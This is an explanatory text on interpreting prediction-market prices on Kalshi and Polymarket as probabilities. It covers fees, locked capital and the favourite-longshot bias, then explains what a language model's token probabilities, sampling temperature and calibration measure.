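Fees also let prices for the same event differ between exchanges. If an election contract costs 49 cents on Polymarket and 51 cents on Kalshi, a trader could buy Yes on Polymarket and No on Kalshi for 98 cents and be sure of receiving $1. But the two fees add up to about 3 cents, so the trade would lose money.

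### Price steps and position limits

Exchanges also restrict which prices traders can offer. During the period that Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi allowed only whole cents from 1 to 99. A contract on an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance could not trade below 1 cent, which implies a probability ten times too high. This affects many contracts, since about two-thirds of the prices in their data were at most 10 cents or at least 90 cents.

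Kalshi has since introduced finer price steps. Its *fixed point migration* (2026), a guide for programmers, lists steps from 1 cent down to 0.01 cents, depending on the contract. Many contracts have finer steps below 10 cents and above 90 cents than in between. Polymarket's main World Cup contracts moved to quarter-cent steps in July 2026. In older data, a price of 1 cent is best read as "1% or less".

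Limits on how much one person can bet can leave too little profit to justify research. With a $1,000 limit, a trader who knows that a contract priced at 50 cents has a 60% chance of paying out can buy 2,000 contracts and expect to earn $200 before fees. If every trader hits the limit, they all stake the same amount, as in Manski's model, and the price reflects only the share of them who think the contract is underpriced.

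Two older prediction markets, the Iowa Electronic Markets and PredictIt, limited how much each trader could invest. Bürgi and colleagues note that Kalshi's licence doesn't require such limits. Kalshi's contract terms do include a "position accountability level", but in US futures markets this is usually a size above which the exchange can question a trader, not a fixed maximum.

### Near-certain contracts that cost less than $1

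Polymarket once offered a contract on the question "Will Jesus Christ return in 2025?" No shares traded at around 96 cents for months. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) attributes the gap between that price and the $1 payout to locked capital rather than a 4% chance of the Second Coming. A trader who spent $1,000 on No at that price would earn about 4.2%, but would have to leave the money on Polymarket for most of the year. US government bonds paid about as much, so even someone certain of the outcome had little reason to pay more than 96 cents.

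Gebele and Matthes therefore treat a price as a discounted probability:

P = E[X] · D(τ)

Here X is the payout, which is 1 or 0, so E[X] is the probability that traders assign to the event. The time until winners can collect their money is τ, and D(τ) is the value today of a dollar guaranteed at that time. D(τ) can be written as exp(−rτ), where r is the yearly return traders require. If r is 5% and settlement is half a year away, D is about 0.975, so a contract that is certain to pay out costs about 97.5 cents. The required return includes the interest traders could earn elsewhere and compensation for the risk that the exchange fails or that they can't sell the contract when they need cash.

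Page and Clemen made an earlier version of this argument in 2013, using prices from the prediction market Intrade. As Bürgi and colleagues summarise it, longshots were overpriced and favourites underpriced when contracts were well over ten days from closing. Near the close, prices no longer differed significantly from win rates, as one would expect if traders had been discounting a distant payout.

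### Estimating the discount

A contract may cost 96 cents because traders discount the payout, because they doubt the outcome, or both. Gebele and Matthes tried to limit the effect of doubt by selecting Polymarket contracts in which either Yes or No had stayed at 90 cents or more for seven days in a row, and excluding those whose prices later reversed sharply. They then grouped the remaining prices by time to settlement and looked at the highest prices in each group, assuming that traders had the least doubt about these contracts.

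If the highest price 180 days before settlement is 98 cents, the buyer earns about 2% in 180 days, or 4.2% a year. Repeating this calculation for other waiting times gives an estimate of D for each. The required return is high in the last days before settlement, because a tenth of a cent is a large return for such a short wait. It levels off at about 20 days and rises again for waits of around eight months.

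To test the estimates, Gebele and Matthes took 154,298 daily prices of 90 cents or more and measured how far each fell short of the eventual payout. The shortfall grew by about 1.7 cents for every additional 100 days until settlement. They then divided each price by D, capping the result at $1, and measured again how fast the shortfall grew with time to settlement. They did this for three versions of D, based on the highest price for each waiting time or on slightly lower ones, and repeated the test with estimates of D from other events.

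| Average required return | Reduction in slope | Reduction when D comes from other events |
|---|---|---|
| 3.06% a year | 47.8% | 56.4% |
| 4.36% a year | 60.2% | 67.2% |
| 6.89% a year | 87.6% | 92.9% |

With the highest required return, the remaining slope is statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the original slope is about 6 cents a year, so a discount of roughly 6% a year would remove most of it, whatever the reason for the discount. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that any remaining doubt about outcomes makes their estimates of required returns too high. This affects the 6.89% estimate most, since it relies on lower prices than the others. The 3.06% estimate is the safest measure of what traders charge for waiting, and it explains only about half of the slope.

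Excluding contracts with sharp reversals is a more serious weakness. It removes some favourites that later lost, which makes the remaining favourites look underpriced. A contract with a year to go has more time to reverse than one with a week to go, so the exclusion could create part of the slope by itself.

Contracts whose outcome is known but which haven't paid out yet provide better evidence for a discount. Gebele and Matthes found many people selling such contracts at around 99.9 cents to get their money a few hours or days earlier. Among the 100 most active buyers in these trades, the median return was 6.2% a year. The outcome is almost certain, although a buyer still bears some risk that the exchange will rule differently.

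### Who bears the discount

The formula P = E[X] · D can't hold for both Yes and No, because traders can exchange one of each for $1 at any time. If D is 0.96 and the event has an 80% chance, the formula gives 76.8 cents for Yes and 19.2 cents for No, a total of 96 cents. Traders would buy both contracts, exchange them for a riskless profit of 4 cents, and repeat this until the two prices added up to about $1.

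The Second Coming contract shows the same problem. If traders are certain that the event won't happen, the formula correctly gives 96 cents for No, but it gives zero for Yes, which must cost about 4 cents when No costs 96. Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that the longshot side can be "mechanically expensive".

Each pair of contracts ties up $1, and its two owners together give up the interest on that dollar. In this example, they lose 4 cents of present value between them. If traders require the outside return, don't mind risk and pay no fees, someone with belief b buys Yes only if b·D is greater than P, and buys No only if (1−b)·D is greater than 1−P. They therefore stay out of the market if their belief is between

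1 − (1−P)/D and P/D

This is another no-trade band. With a year to go and D = 0.96, it looks like this:

| Price of Yes | Beliefs at which nobody trades |
|---|---|
| 4 cents | 0% to 4.2% |
| 20 cents | 16.7% to 20.8% |
| 50 cents | 47.9% to 52.1% |
| 80 cents | 79.2% to 83.3% |
| 96 cents | 95.8% to 100% |

The band is always about 4.2 percentage points wide, but most of it lies below prices under 50 cents and above prices over 50 cents. A longshot can stay at 4 cents even if every potential seller considers the event impossible, because selling Yes means locking up 96 cents to earn 4. People who buy Yes for fun, or in the hope of reselling it at a higher price, pay No holders for waiting.

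Dividing a price by D is correct only if the other side bears the whole cost. If D is 0.96 and Yes trades at 80 cents, dividing the price of Yes by D gives a probability of 83.3%. Dividing the price of No instead gives 20.8% for No, and therefore 79.2% for Yes. If both sides lose the same number of cents, the probability of Yes is 0.5 + (P − 0.5)/D, or 81.3%, where P is the price of Yes in dollars. If each side's loss is proportional to its stake, the probability is 80% and the price needs no correction.

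Prices alone can't show which of these cases applies. The slope Gebele and Matthes found suggests that buyers of longshots bear much of the cost when the favourite is above 90 cents. This makes sense because the favourite's buyers put up nearly all the money and have the most interest to lose. At 50 cents, both sides put up the same amount, so there is no obvious reason to raise either price. For mid-range prices, it is better to use D to widen the range of plausible probabilities than to calculate a new probability.

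The correction also barely improves overall accuracy. In a larger set of prices from the same study, dividing by D improved the Brier score by less than 1% at every horizon. It reduced the squared calibration error by 1% for contracts within 30 days of settlement and by 20% for those more than 180 days away.

### Releasing capital or paying interest on it

If locked capital causes the discount, contracts that release some of the money early should trade closer to $1. Polymarket allows early release for some events with several mutually exclusive outcomes. In an election with candidates A, B and C, for example, a trader who owns No on A and No on B will receive $1 if A or B wins and $2 if C wins. A dollar plus a Yes contract on C would pay the same amounts. Polymarket lets the trader exchange the two No contracts for the dollar and the Yes contract, so the trader can use the dollar immediately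 instead of waiting for settlement.

With m such No contracts on candidates who have almost no chance, Gebele and Matthes show that the average price of No should be

1 − (1−D)/m

If D is 0.96, a single No that can't be converted costs 96 cents. With conversion and five candidates, four of them hopeless, the average No on a hopeless candidate costs 99 cents. With eight candidates, seven of them hopeless, it costs 99.4 cents. Prices roughly followed this pattern. Near-certain contracts traded closer to $1 when they could be converted, and events with six to eight outcomes were generally closer than events with three to five. In a convertible market with eight candidates, locked capital should add only about half a cent to a hopeless candidate's price, so it is hard to explain a price of 3 cents this way.

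Interest on collateral, the money traders leave with the exchange, should also reduce the discount. If an exchange pays 4% and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, they lose nothing by waiting, apart from the risks of the exchange itself. Kalshi pays interest on collateral, and its near-certain contracts were mostly priced closer to $1 than Polymarket's non-convertible ones, and their prices differed less between short and long waits. Gebele and Matthes consider this comparison only suggestive, because the two exchanges also differ in users, fees and rules. They cite more direct evidence from a 2026 market experiment by Maresca, in which interest on open positions removed about 83% of the distortion in long-term prices.

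Polymarket later introduced a 4% reward for holding some long-term contracts. Gebele and Matthes warn that this could make prices in unrewarded markets less accurate. A trader who holds both Yes and No in a rewarded market may earn 4% whatever the outcome, and might then demand a higher return for holding near-certain contracts that earn no reward. Gebele and Matthes haven't yet seen clear signs of this.

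### The resolver's ruling

A binary contract pays according to a ruling on whether the event occurred, and the ruling can differ from what happened. On Polymarket, anyone can propose an outcome, which becomes final if nobody challenges it within two hours. A disputed proposal can go to a vote. The price should therefore reflect the probability of a Yes ruling, which is

p × (1 − e₁) + (1 − p) × e₀

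where e₁ is the chance that the resolver rules No although the event occurred, and e₀ the chance of a Yes ruling although it didn't. Errors matter most for rare events. If an event has a 0.1% chance and each error has a 1% chance, a Yes ruling has a probability of 1.1%, eleven times that of the event. Paying interest on collateral does nothing to reduce this gap.

Even without an error, a contract's rules may define the event more narrowly than its title does. Gebele and Matthes describe a Polymarket contract titled "Will Russia capture Kostyantynivka by August 31?", about a town in eastern Ukraine. The contract concerned the town's railway station, and the main evidence was the shading on a map published by the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. Polymarket later clarified that the shading had to remain through the map's next full daily update, and that shading for infiltration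 alone by Russian troops didn't count. The contract settled as No on 1 September 2025. Its price therefore didn't measure Russia's chances of entering the town.

Kalshi's published rules for planned contracts on concert cancellations separate the payout from the event even more clearly. A contract will pay out if JamBase, a concert website, lists the show as cancelled before its scheduled start, even if the organisers later reinstate the show and it takes place.

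## The favorite–longshot bias

Racetrack bettors have long paid too much for unlikely horses and too little for likely ones, a pattern known as the favorite–longshot bias. Locked capital can explain why a contract with almost no chance of winning trades at 4 cents when settlement is a year away, but it can't explain the bias at racetracks, which pay out within minutes of the race.

### Origins at the racetrack

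Most American racetracks use parimutuel betting. The track pools all bets on a race, deducts a percentage called the take, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winner. The odds depend only on how bettors divide their money among the horses. At odds of 4/1, a winning $1 bet returns $5, including the original dollar, so a claim to $1 if the horse wins costs 20 cents.

In *Odds Adjustments by American Horse-Race Bettors* (1949), the psychologist Griffith compared betting odds with the results of 1,386 races. If bettors judge horses correctly and there is no take, a hundred horses at 4/1 should include 20 winners. After correcting for the take, which averaged 13%, Griffith found too many winners among favourites and too few among longshots. Odds and results agreed at about a 16% chance of winning. Griffith then repeated the analysis for races from August 1934, when bettors had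 much less money, and found that odds and results agreed at 18%.

Mukhtar Ali reported the same pattern in 1977 from more than 20,000 races, according to *Time-Varying Favorite—Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (Qiu and Qiu, 2026). Thaler and Ziemba (1988), in *Anomalies*, explained that the pattern should interest economists because bets should be easier to price correctly than shares. A bet has a fixed end at which its value becomes certain, while the value of a share today depends partly on what somebody will pay for it tomorrow.

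*Explaining the Favorite-Longshot Bias* (Snowberg and Wolfers, 2010) uses a much larger dataset, which covers every horse that started a race in the United States from 1992 to 2001, about 6.4 million starts. Bets at odds of 100/1 or longer lost 61% on average, while random bets lost 23% and bets on the favourite in every race lost 5.5%. The bias was about as strong in Britain, where bookmakers set the odds. But two studies of more than 5,000 races in Hong Kong found no bias.

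### Small errors, large losses

These losses make the odds look like worse forecasts than they are. Suppose a 5-cent contract wins 3% of the time. The price is off by only 2 percentage points, but buyers get back an average of 3 cents for every 5 they spend, a loss of 40%. People who buy the other side at 95 cents win 97% of the time and gain an average of 2.1%. The percentages differ so much because the same 2 cents is measured against a much larger stake.

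This also means the average return across contracts can be negative even though no money leaves the market. Returns of −40% and +2.1% average about −19%.

The 2-point error hardly matters in a headline, but somebody deciding how much to spend on insurance against the event would overestimate the risk by two-thirds. In logits the error is 0.53, as large as mistaking 37% for 50%.

### Makers and takers on Kalshi

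Bürgi and colleagues looked for the bias in 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025. They used the last price before each contract closed and, where possible, earlier prices at 24-hour intervals for up to ten days. Buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost more than 60% on average after fees, while buyers of contracts priced above 50 cents made small gains. Kalshi's minimum price of 1 cent probably contributed to the losses.

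A straight line fitted to the Yes contracts summarises the error in percentage points:

win rate − price = −1.74 + 0.034 × price

On average, a 5-cent contract should win about 3.4% of the time, a 50-cent contract almost exactly half the time, and a 95-cent contract about 96.5% of the time. The slope of the line relating win rate to price varies with a contract's subject.

The average return was −9.6% for makers and −31.5% for takers. Takers got worse prices, paid all the fees, and bought 56% of the contracts that cost 10 cents or less. Makers also lost money on cheap contracts, but gained 2.6% on average when they paid 50 cents or more. Both averages can be negative because each contract counts equally, whatever its price.

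The bias persisted even in heavily traded contracts. The slope was 0.045 in the least-traded fifth of contracts and 0.032 in the most-traded fifth. The slope fell from 0.048 in 2024 to 0.021 in 2025. Research that Bürgi and colleagues cite found no such bias in the Iowa Electronic Markets, where traders could invest only small sums.

### Three averages of the same Polymarket trades

On Polymarket, the evidence for the bias depends on how one averages returns. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million trades by 2.48 million accounts between November 2022 and March 2026. They calculated what each purchase would have earned before fees if held until settlement.

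| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents | 95% confidence interval | Return at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contract | −6.3% | −8.4% to −4.2% | +0.28% |
| Each dollar spent | −19.3% | −47.0% to +8.3% | +0.83% |
| Each event | +4.1% | +1.3% to +6.9% | +0.39% |

An event on Polymarket can contain many contracts, such as one for each candidate in an election. Suppose longshot buyers gain 20% in an event with a single contract and lose 12% on every contract in an event with nine. Their average return is 4% across the two events but −8.8% across the ten contracts. If they spend $10 on the first event and $190 on the second, they lose 10.4% of their money.

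Polymarket's data have the same structure. Longshots did worse in events with many contracts, so weighting each event equally, rather than each contract, raises the average return by 10.3 percentage points. Longshots also did worse in the events that attracted the most longshot money, so weighting events by that money lowers the return by 23.4 points. Changing how contracts are weighted within an event has almost no effect on the return.

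Which of the three averages to use depends on the purpose. The dollar average estimates how much longshot buyers lost as a group, but its interval is too wide to establish that they lost money. The contract average applies to someone who picks contracts at random from Polymarket's list, and the event average applies to someone who picks an event at random.

For a reader of prices, the errors in probability matter more than the returns. With each contract bought counted equally, the average longshot purchase cost 1.17 cents and won about 0.94% of the time. The errors were much larger in the middle of the price range. With the same weighting, purchases between 35 and 40 cents won 5.9 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and purchases between 60 and 65 cents won 7.3 points more often. Studies of only the cheapest and most expensive contracts miss these errors.

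The bias was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency. In sports, longshots gained 2.4% when contracts were weighted equally and 18% when dollars were, although both intervals include zero. Sports supplied more than half of the contracts with longshot purchases, so the overall average loss of 6.3% implies a loss of roughly 16% in the other categories.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe don't identify the reason for the exception. Traders' ability to compare sports contracts with bookmakers' odds doesn't explain much, because those odds usually have the bias too.

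### Contracts that break the pattern

The favorite–longshot bias is often reversed in Kalshi's contracts about particular people and companies. Yes may be too expensive at 80 cents, for example, which makes No too cheap at 20. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, compared these contracts with others on broad subjects such as inflation, share indices and the price of Bitcoin. They averaged the Yes price over the first 80% of each contract's trading, before prices moved close to the final outcome.

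In the contracts on people and companies, Yes was too expensive at every price level, by an average of 4.5 percentage points. The average gap in the broad contracts was 0.2 points. Contracts on people and companies priced at 40 to 49 cents settled as Yes 37% of the time. A trader who corrected only for the favorite–longshot bias would therefore raise an 80-cent Yes price on, for example, a celebrity's attendance at an event, when they should lower it.

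The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi contracts of all kinds shows no such overpricing at 50 cents. Their data end in April 2025, only months after takers in contracts on people and companies began, in late 2024, to consistently choose the losing side more often than chance would explain.

Qiu and Qiu found another exception in Polymarket's contracts on the highest temperature of the day. Each event divides the possible temperatures into ranges, usually 7 to 11, and one range wins. The study covers 2,189 events in ten cities from December 2025 to July 2026.

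Two days before the temperature peak, contracts at 10 cents or less were too expensive by about 0.9 percentage points. This error faded as forecasts improved. Six hours before the peak, however, contracts between 75 and 95 cents were too expensive by about 10 points. Traders were apparently too sure of the leading range, which is the opposite of the favorite–longshot bias.

Qiu and Qiu measured this error on earlier months, then tested whether it persisted by simulating buying No against these favourites in July 2026. The return was 51% after fees, but it came from only 184 trades, and the interval runs from about 2% to 103%. The simulation also ignores spreads. The timing could be a problem too if the six hours are counted back from the actual peak, because this selects against favourites on days when the temperature kept rising for longer than traders expected.

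### Love of risk or misjudged probabilities

Some bettors may like a small chance of a large win enough to accept a poor average return. Others may be indifferent to risk but treat a tiny chance as larger than it is. Snowberg and Wolfers showed that ordinary bets on the winner can't distinguish these explanations, because any pattern of returns can be fitted by either a taste for risk or a set of misjudgments. Even small misjudgments can fit their American data well, with bettors treating a 1% chance as 1.6% and a 90% chance as 88%.

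They therefore looked at exactas, which are bets on the first two horses in the correct order. Take one horse at 4/1 and another at 9/1. Claims to $1 if they win cost 20 and 10 cents. If bettors judge the race for first place and then the race for second, they should price the exacta with the 4/1 horse first at

0.20 × 0.10 / (1 − 0.20) = 0.025

or odds of 39/1. The division by 1 − 0.20 reflects that the winner can't also come second. With the 9/1 horse first, the same calculation gives 44/1. The average odds in the data were 39/1 and 44/1.

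Bettors who love risk would accept large average losses on a single horse at 39/1. They would find an exacta at 39/1 just as exciting, so they should have accepted worse odds on exactas than bettors actually did. The misjudgment model came closer to the actual price than the risk-love model for 58% of 197,551 exactas and for 71% of trifectas, which require the first three horses in order.

This is good evidence against a simple love of long odds at the racetrack. It doesn't prove that bettors misjudge probabilities, because the test works only if they judge each stage separately. Bettors who misjudge the exacta as one unlikely event would price it exactly as risk-lovers would.

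Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe ranked Polymarket accounts by how much they had favoured longshots over the previous six months. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by dollar value, so some people do seek out longshots. But this group lost 22.0% and other longshot buyers lost 20.3%. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe consider these similar losses evidence against explanations based on a group with unusual tastes. The evidence is weak, because if enthusiasts push up a price, everyone who buys at that price gets the same poor return.

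Misjudgment of small chances is also an incomplete explanation. If people generally overestimated small chances, the bias should appear in sports, in Hong Kong and on the Iowa markets. The distortions should also be largest at very low and very high probabilities, but Polymarket's errors in percentage points were largest in the middle. Overestimating small chances also can't explain why Yes is too expensive at 80 cents. Experience only partly reduces losses on longshots, which were 38% for the least experienced fifth of Polymarket accounts and 22% for the most experienced fifth.

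### Insiders

A bookmaker who sells a $1 claim to someone who already knows it will pay out loses 95 cents if the price was 5 cents, but only 5 cents if the price was 95 cents. In papers from 1991 and 1992, the economist Hyun Song Shin showed that a bookmaker with no competitors should protect itself by making longshots especially expensive. Without insiders, Shin's bookmaker has no reason to distort the odds, so the bias should grow with the amount of inside information.

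This can't be the whole explanation, because parimutuel pools have no bookmaker and still show the bias. Whelan (2023), in *Risk Aversion and Favourite-Longshot Bias in a Competitive Fixed-Odds Betting Market*, also doubts that the model suits online sports betting, where bookmakers compete and information about well-known players is public. Yet bets on longshots lost much more than bets on favourites in 56,004 professional tennis matches between 2011 and 2022.

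Kalshi does have insiders. In February 2026, a contract on whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl fell from about 70 cents to 30 after his stepson mentioned the family's plans at a fraternity event and fraternity members bought No. Bartlett and O'Hara found that trades moved prices more, and more permanently, in contracts on people and companies than in broad ones, as one would expect if more of the traders in the narrower contracts were informed.

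Makers on Kalshi, however, can't do what Shin's bookmaker does, because a competitor would offer a better price. If 20% of the takers who buy Yes at 50 cents know it will win, makers need to charge 10 cents above the fair price to break even. The actual margin averages about 3 cents. Makers cover the rest of their losses with money from takers who are too optimistic about Yes, and this optimism raises prices at every level, not only for longshots.

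Private information can also cause the bias without a bookmaker. In *Surprised by the Parimutuel Odds?* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2009), each bettor knows something different, and the final odds reveal what the others knew. A heavily backed horse is then even more likely to win than its odds suggest, but it's too late to bet more. *Fair Odds for Noisy Probabilities* (2018) notes that the bias disappears or reverses when private information is poor. This explanation works well for racetracks but less well for Kalshi and Polymarket, where traders can respond to a price as soon as they see it.

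### Disagreement

Disagreement can produce the bias even if traders are right on average. Suppose a favourite has an 80% chance and traders' beliefs are spread evenly between 70% and 90%. If everybody stakes the same amount, as in Manski's model, the price must equal the share of traders whose beliefs are above it:

π = (0.90 − π) / 0.20

The solution is a price of 75 cents for the favourite, which is 5 cents too low, and 25 cents for the longshot, which is 5 cents too high. Ali proposed an explanation of this kind in 1977.

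The result depends on how the market sets prices. Competing bookmakers who know the true chance and don't mind risk would offer fair odds minus their costs, whatever bettors believe. Whelan shows that the bias returns if bookmakers dislike risk. With the same beliefs and a 5% margin, 44% of potential bettors back the longshot and 29% back the favourite. Bookmakers would then lose a lot if the longshot won, so they offer worse odds on it.

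Disagreement among traders doesn't explain the returns on Kalshi on its own. Suppose an event has a 90% chance and an optimistic taker pays 93 cents for Yes. The maker gets No for 7 cents when it is worth 10, and so gains 43% on average. If disagreement were the only cause, makers would earn their highest returns on cheap contracts, but they lost money on them.

Bürgi and colleagues could reproduce the data only by also assuming that traders' average belief is too close to 50%. In their model, it lies 9% of the way from the true probability to 50%, so traders on average think an event with a 5% chance has about a 9% chance. This misjudgment explains why makers lose on cheap contracts, and disagreement among traders explains why takers lose more. Together, the two fit the Kalshi data better than either alone, although Bürgi and colleagues chose the size of the misjudgment to match these same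 returns.

### Locked capital

If locked capital were the main cause, the bias should shrink as settlement approaches. On Kalshi it barely shrank, with the slope of the error going from 0.038 ten days before the close to 0.036 on the last day.

The bias should also be smaller in Polymarket events that let traders release some of their capital early. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found the opposite: losses per dollar on longshots were 26% in these events and 10% in others. The comparison is not decisive because the two groups contain different kinds of events. For near-certain contracts, Gebele and Matthes found prices closer to $1 where traders could release capital. Locked capital probably explains part of the overpricing of longshots many months before settlement, but little of it in the final days.

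### Why traders haven't removed the bias

The racetrack's take keeps arbitrage from eliminating the bias. Bets on favourites in the American data still lost 5.5%, so people who knew about the bias could lose less by backing favourites but couldn't make money. Snowberg and Wolfers found no profits from betting on extreme favourites in any of their data, although *Anomalies* had suggested such bets were profitable. In the model in *Parallax and Tax* (2019), arbitrageurs, who look for mispriced bets, stop buying favourites once the remaining error no longer covers the fees. Some professionals do make profits with more complicated methods. According to Ziemba's *Pari-mutuel betting markets* (2023), betting syndicates now operate at racetracks much like hedge funds.

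On Kalshi, makers who paid 50 cents or more earned 2.6% per contract on average, often within days. To explain why traders had not competed these returns away, Bürgi and colleagues suggest that the markets were too small to interest professionals, that few people knew about the bias, and that the risk was too high. Risk is the least convincing reason. The returns had a standard deviation of 33%, but a trader can spread money over many contracts, and with 1,000 independent bets of equal size, the standard deviation of the average return would be about 1%. Market size is a more serious obstacle, because even in the most active tenth of contracts, total trading averaged only about $526,000, and a large order would have moved the price.

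Insiders make selling Yes to every taker riskier than its average return suggests. According to Bartlett and O'Hara, this strategy would have earned $9.9 million before fees in the contracts on people and companies, while makers who traded on both sides earned $4.6 million in total. But its profits varied more than three times as much from contract to contract, and the worst fifth of its results all came from contracts that settled as Yes. In some of these, the buyers presumably knew the outcome. Makers who also buy Yes from mistaken sellers recover part of their losses in such contracts.

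Several large trading firms, including Citadel Securities, stayed away from Kalshi during the period studied, partly because they couldn't hedge their positions. Takers in contracts on people and companies lost more often as Kalshi grew. Until late 2024, they lost about as often as they would have if their choice of Yes or No had been unrelated to the outcome. By early 2026, they were losing 10 to 18 percentage points more often than that. But their average loss stayed between about 1 and 3 cents per contract because their wins grew larger relative to their losses. Bartlett and O'Hara attribute the more frequent losses to optimistic buyers arriving faster than people willing to bet against them.

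## What a language model's token probabilities measure

A language model's token probabilities measure how likely a passage is to continue in a certain way, not how likely a statement is to be true. Nobody trades on them, so risk premia, fees and locked capital don't distort them. A base model's training rewards accurate probabilities of text, but post-training then shifts them towards whatever the developers rewarded.

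### From scores to the probability of an answer

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each one and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_j)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Machine-learning papers call these scores logits, but a single score is not the log odds of anything. Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities.

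Suppose that after the question about the Senate seat, "Yes" has a score of 2, "No" has 1 and "Perhaps" has 0, and all other scores are too low to matter. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. The probabilities are therefore 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

A language model often gives much of the probability to tokens that don't answer the question yet, such as "The" or "I". If "Yes" has 0.35 and "No" has 0.15, 0.35 should not be read as the model's probability of Yes. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) divides each permitted answer's probability by the total for all permitted answers, which gives 0.35 / 0.50 = 0.70 for Yes. On tasks with a fixed list of answers, this gave an improvement of up to 33% in a standard measure of how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The method assumes that answers beginning with "The" or "I" would divide between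 Yes and No in the same proportion.

For an answer of several tokens, the chain rule multiplies the probability of each token given everything before it:

P(answer | question) = P(y₁ | question) × P(y₂ | question, y₁) × … × P(y_T | question, y₁ … y_{T−1})

If each word is one token, the probability of "The capital is Canberra" might be 0.16 × 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 0.15. Nearly all the uncertainty is in the first word, because few other continuations are likely after "The".

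### Sampling temperature

Software usually picks the next token at random, but first it can divide all the scores by a number called the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities as they are. Lower temperatures favour the leading token, and higher ones spread the probability more evenly. For the three scores above:

| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
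| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

As the temperature approaches zero, the software picks "Yes" every time. Anyone who asks a model the same question repeatedly and counts the answers therefore needs to know this setting. Ten identical answers at a temperature near zero say nothing about how close the alternatives were. (Researchers also fit a temperature to past outcomes to correct a model's probabilities, which is a separate use of the same formula.)

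### What training on text rewards

During pre-training, the penalty for each token is −ln(x), where x is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of this penalty is the cross-entropy. Suppose the training text contains many passages that the model cannot tell apart, and "Yes" comes next in 70% of them and "No" in the rest. If the model gives "Yes" a probability of x, its average penalty is

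−0.7 ln(x) − 0.3 ln(1−x)

If one token follows a context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, a model that gives them probabilities x and 1 − x has an average cross-entropy loss of −0.7 ln x − 0.3 ln(1 − x). This loss is 0.693 at x = 0.5 and 0.765 at x = 0.9, and reaches its minimum of 0.611 at x = 0.7. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so the model does best by matching the frequencies in its training text. Xie and colleagues describe the same fact using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The cross-entropy is a fixed amount plus the KL divergence between the text and the model, so lowering one lowers the other.

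A language model's token probabilities are scored against the token that actually comes next in the text. Suppose nine out of ten passages that begin "Humans use only" continue with "10% of their brains". A perfectly calibrated base model would give that continuation a probability of 90%, even though the claim is false.

Texts that contain an exam question and its answer usually contain the right answer, so an answer coming next in the text and that answer being correct are nearly the same event. Text written before an election, however, contains opinions about the result, so a base model can match that text perfectly and still be as wrong as the people who wrote it. How closely its probability of "Yes" resembles the probability of the outcome depends on how well those people's answers matched real outcomes.

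Under certain assumptions, a calibrated next-token model must give some probability to false facts, according to a 2024 result by Kalai and Vempala cited in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that it would be easy to build a system that never makes a false statement. The system could look up answers to a fixed set of questions in a database, do sums with a calculator and otherwise reply "I don't know". But it would be a badly calibrated model of text, because people write many other things.

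### One answer in several wordings

Here is how a model might distribute its probability when somebody asks for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.25 |
| "It's Canberra" | 0.20 |
| "The capital is Canberra" | 0.15 |
| Other wordings that name Canberra | 0.10 |
| "Sydney" | 0.28 |
| Other wordings that name Sydney | 0.02 |

A language model asked for the capital of Australia can name Canberra in 70% of answers sampled at temperature 1, even when its most probable single string is wrong and no string with the right answer has a probability above 0.25. Katz (2026), in *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains*, calls this surface form competition, a term from a 2021 paper by Holtzman and colleagues. Capitalization alone can cause it, since "Paris" and "PARIS" are different strings that share the probability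 of one answer.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem because a single letter stands for each answer. For open questions, one can sample many answers and group them by meaning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) describes the best-known version, semantic entropy, as unaffected by paraphrase. Entropy is the average of −ln(probability) and is higher when the probability is more spread out. It is 1.62 across the six rows of the table but only 0.61 across the two cities, so most of the apparent uncertainty was about wording.

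Length normalization, which uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities, corrects for an answer's length but not its wording. "The capital is Canberra" has four tokens and a probability of 0.15, so its normalized score is the fourth root of 0.15, or 0.62. "Sydney" has one token, so its score stays at 0.28. The right answer now scores higher, but only because "capital" and "is" were easy to predict.

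The same predictable words also raise the normalized scores of wrong answers. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.03 after "The capital is", the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.005 and a normalized score of 0.26. The one-word answer "Sydney" scores only slightly higher, although the model generates it about 60 times as often. Normalized scores can help rank answers of different lengths, but they don't add up to 1 and shouldn't be read as probabilities.

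### Calibration about meaning

Pre-training does not explicitly train a model on meanings, so there is no obvious reason why the 70% for Canberra should match how often such answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) finds that the two usually match for base models, and proposes an explanation.

Suppose that whenever a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then reduce its cross-entropy by lowering the probability of every string with that meaning and raising the probability of the others. Moving from 70% to 60% would reduce cross-entropy by an average of about 0.023 per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is calibrated about meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would help. They then assume that pre-training finds every such improvement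 that is easy for the model to learn.

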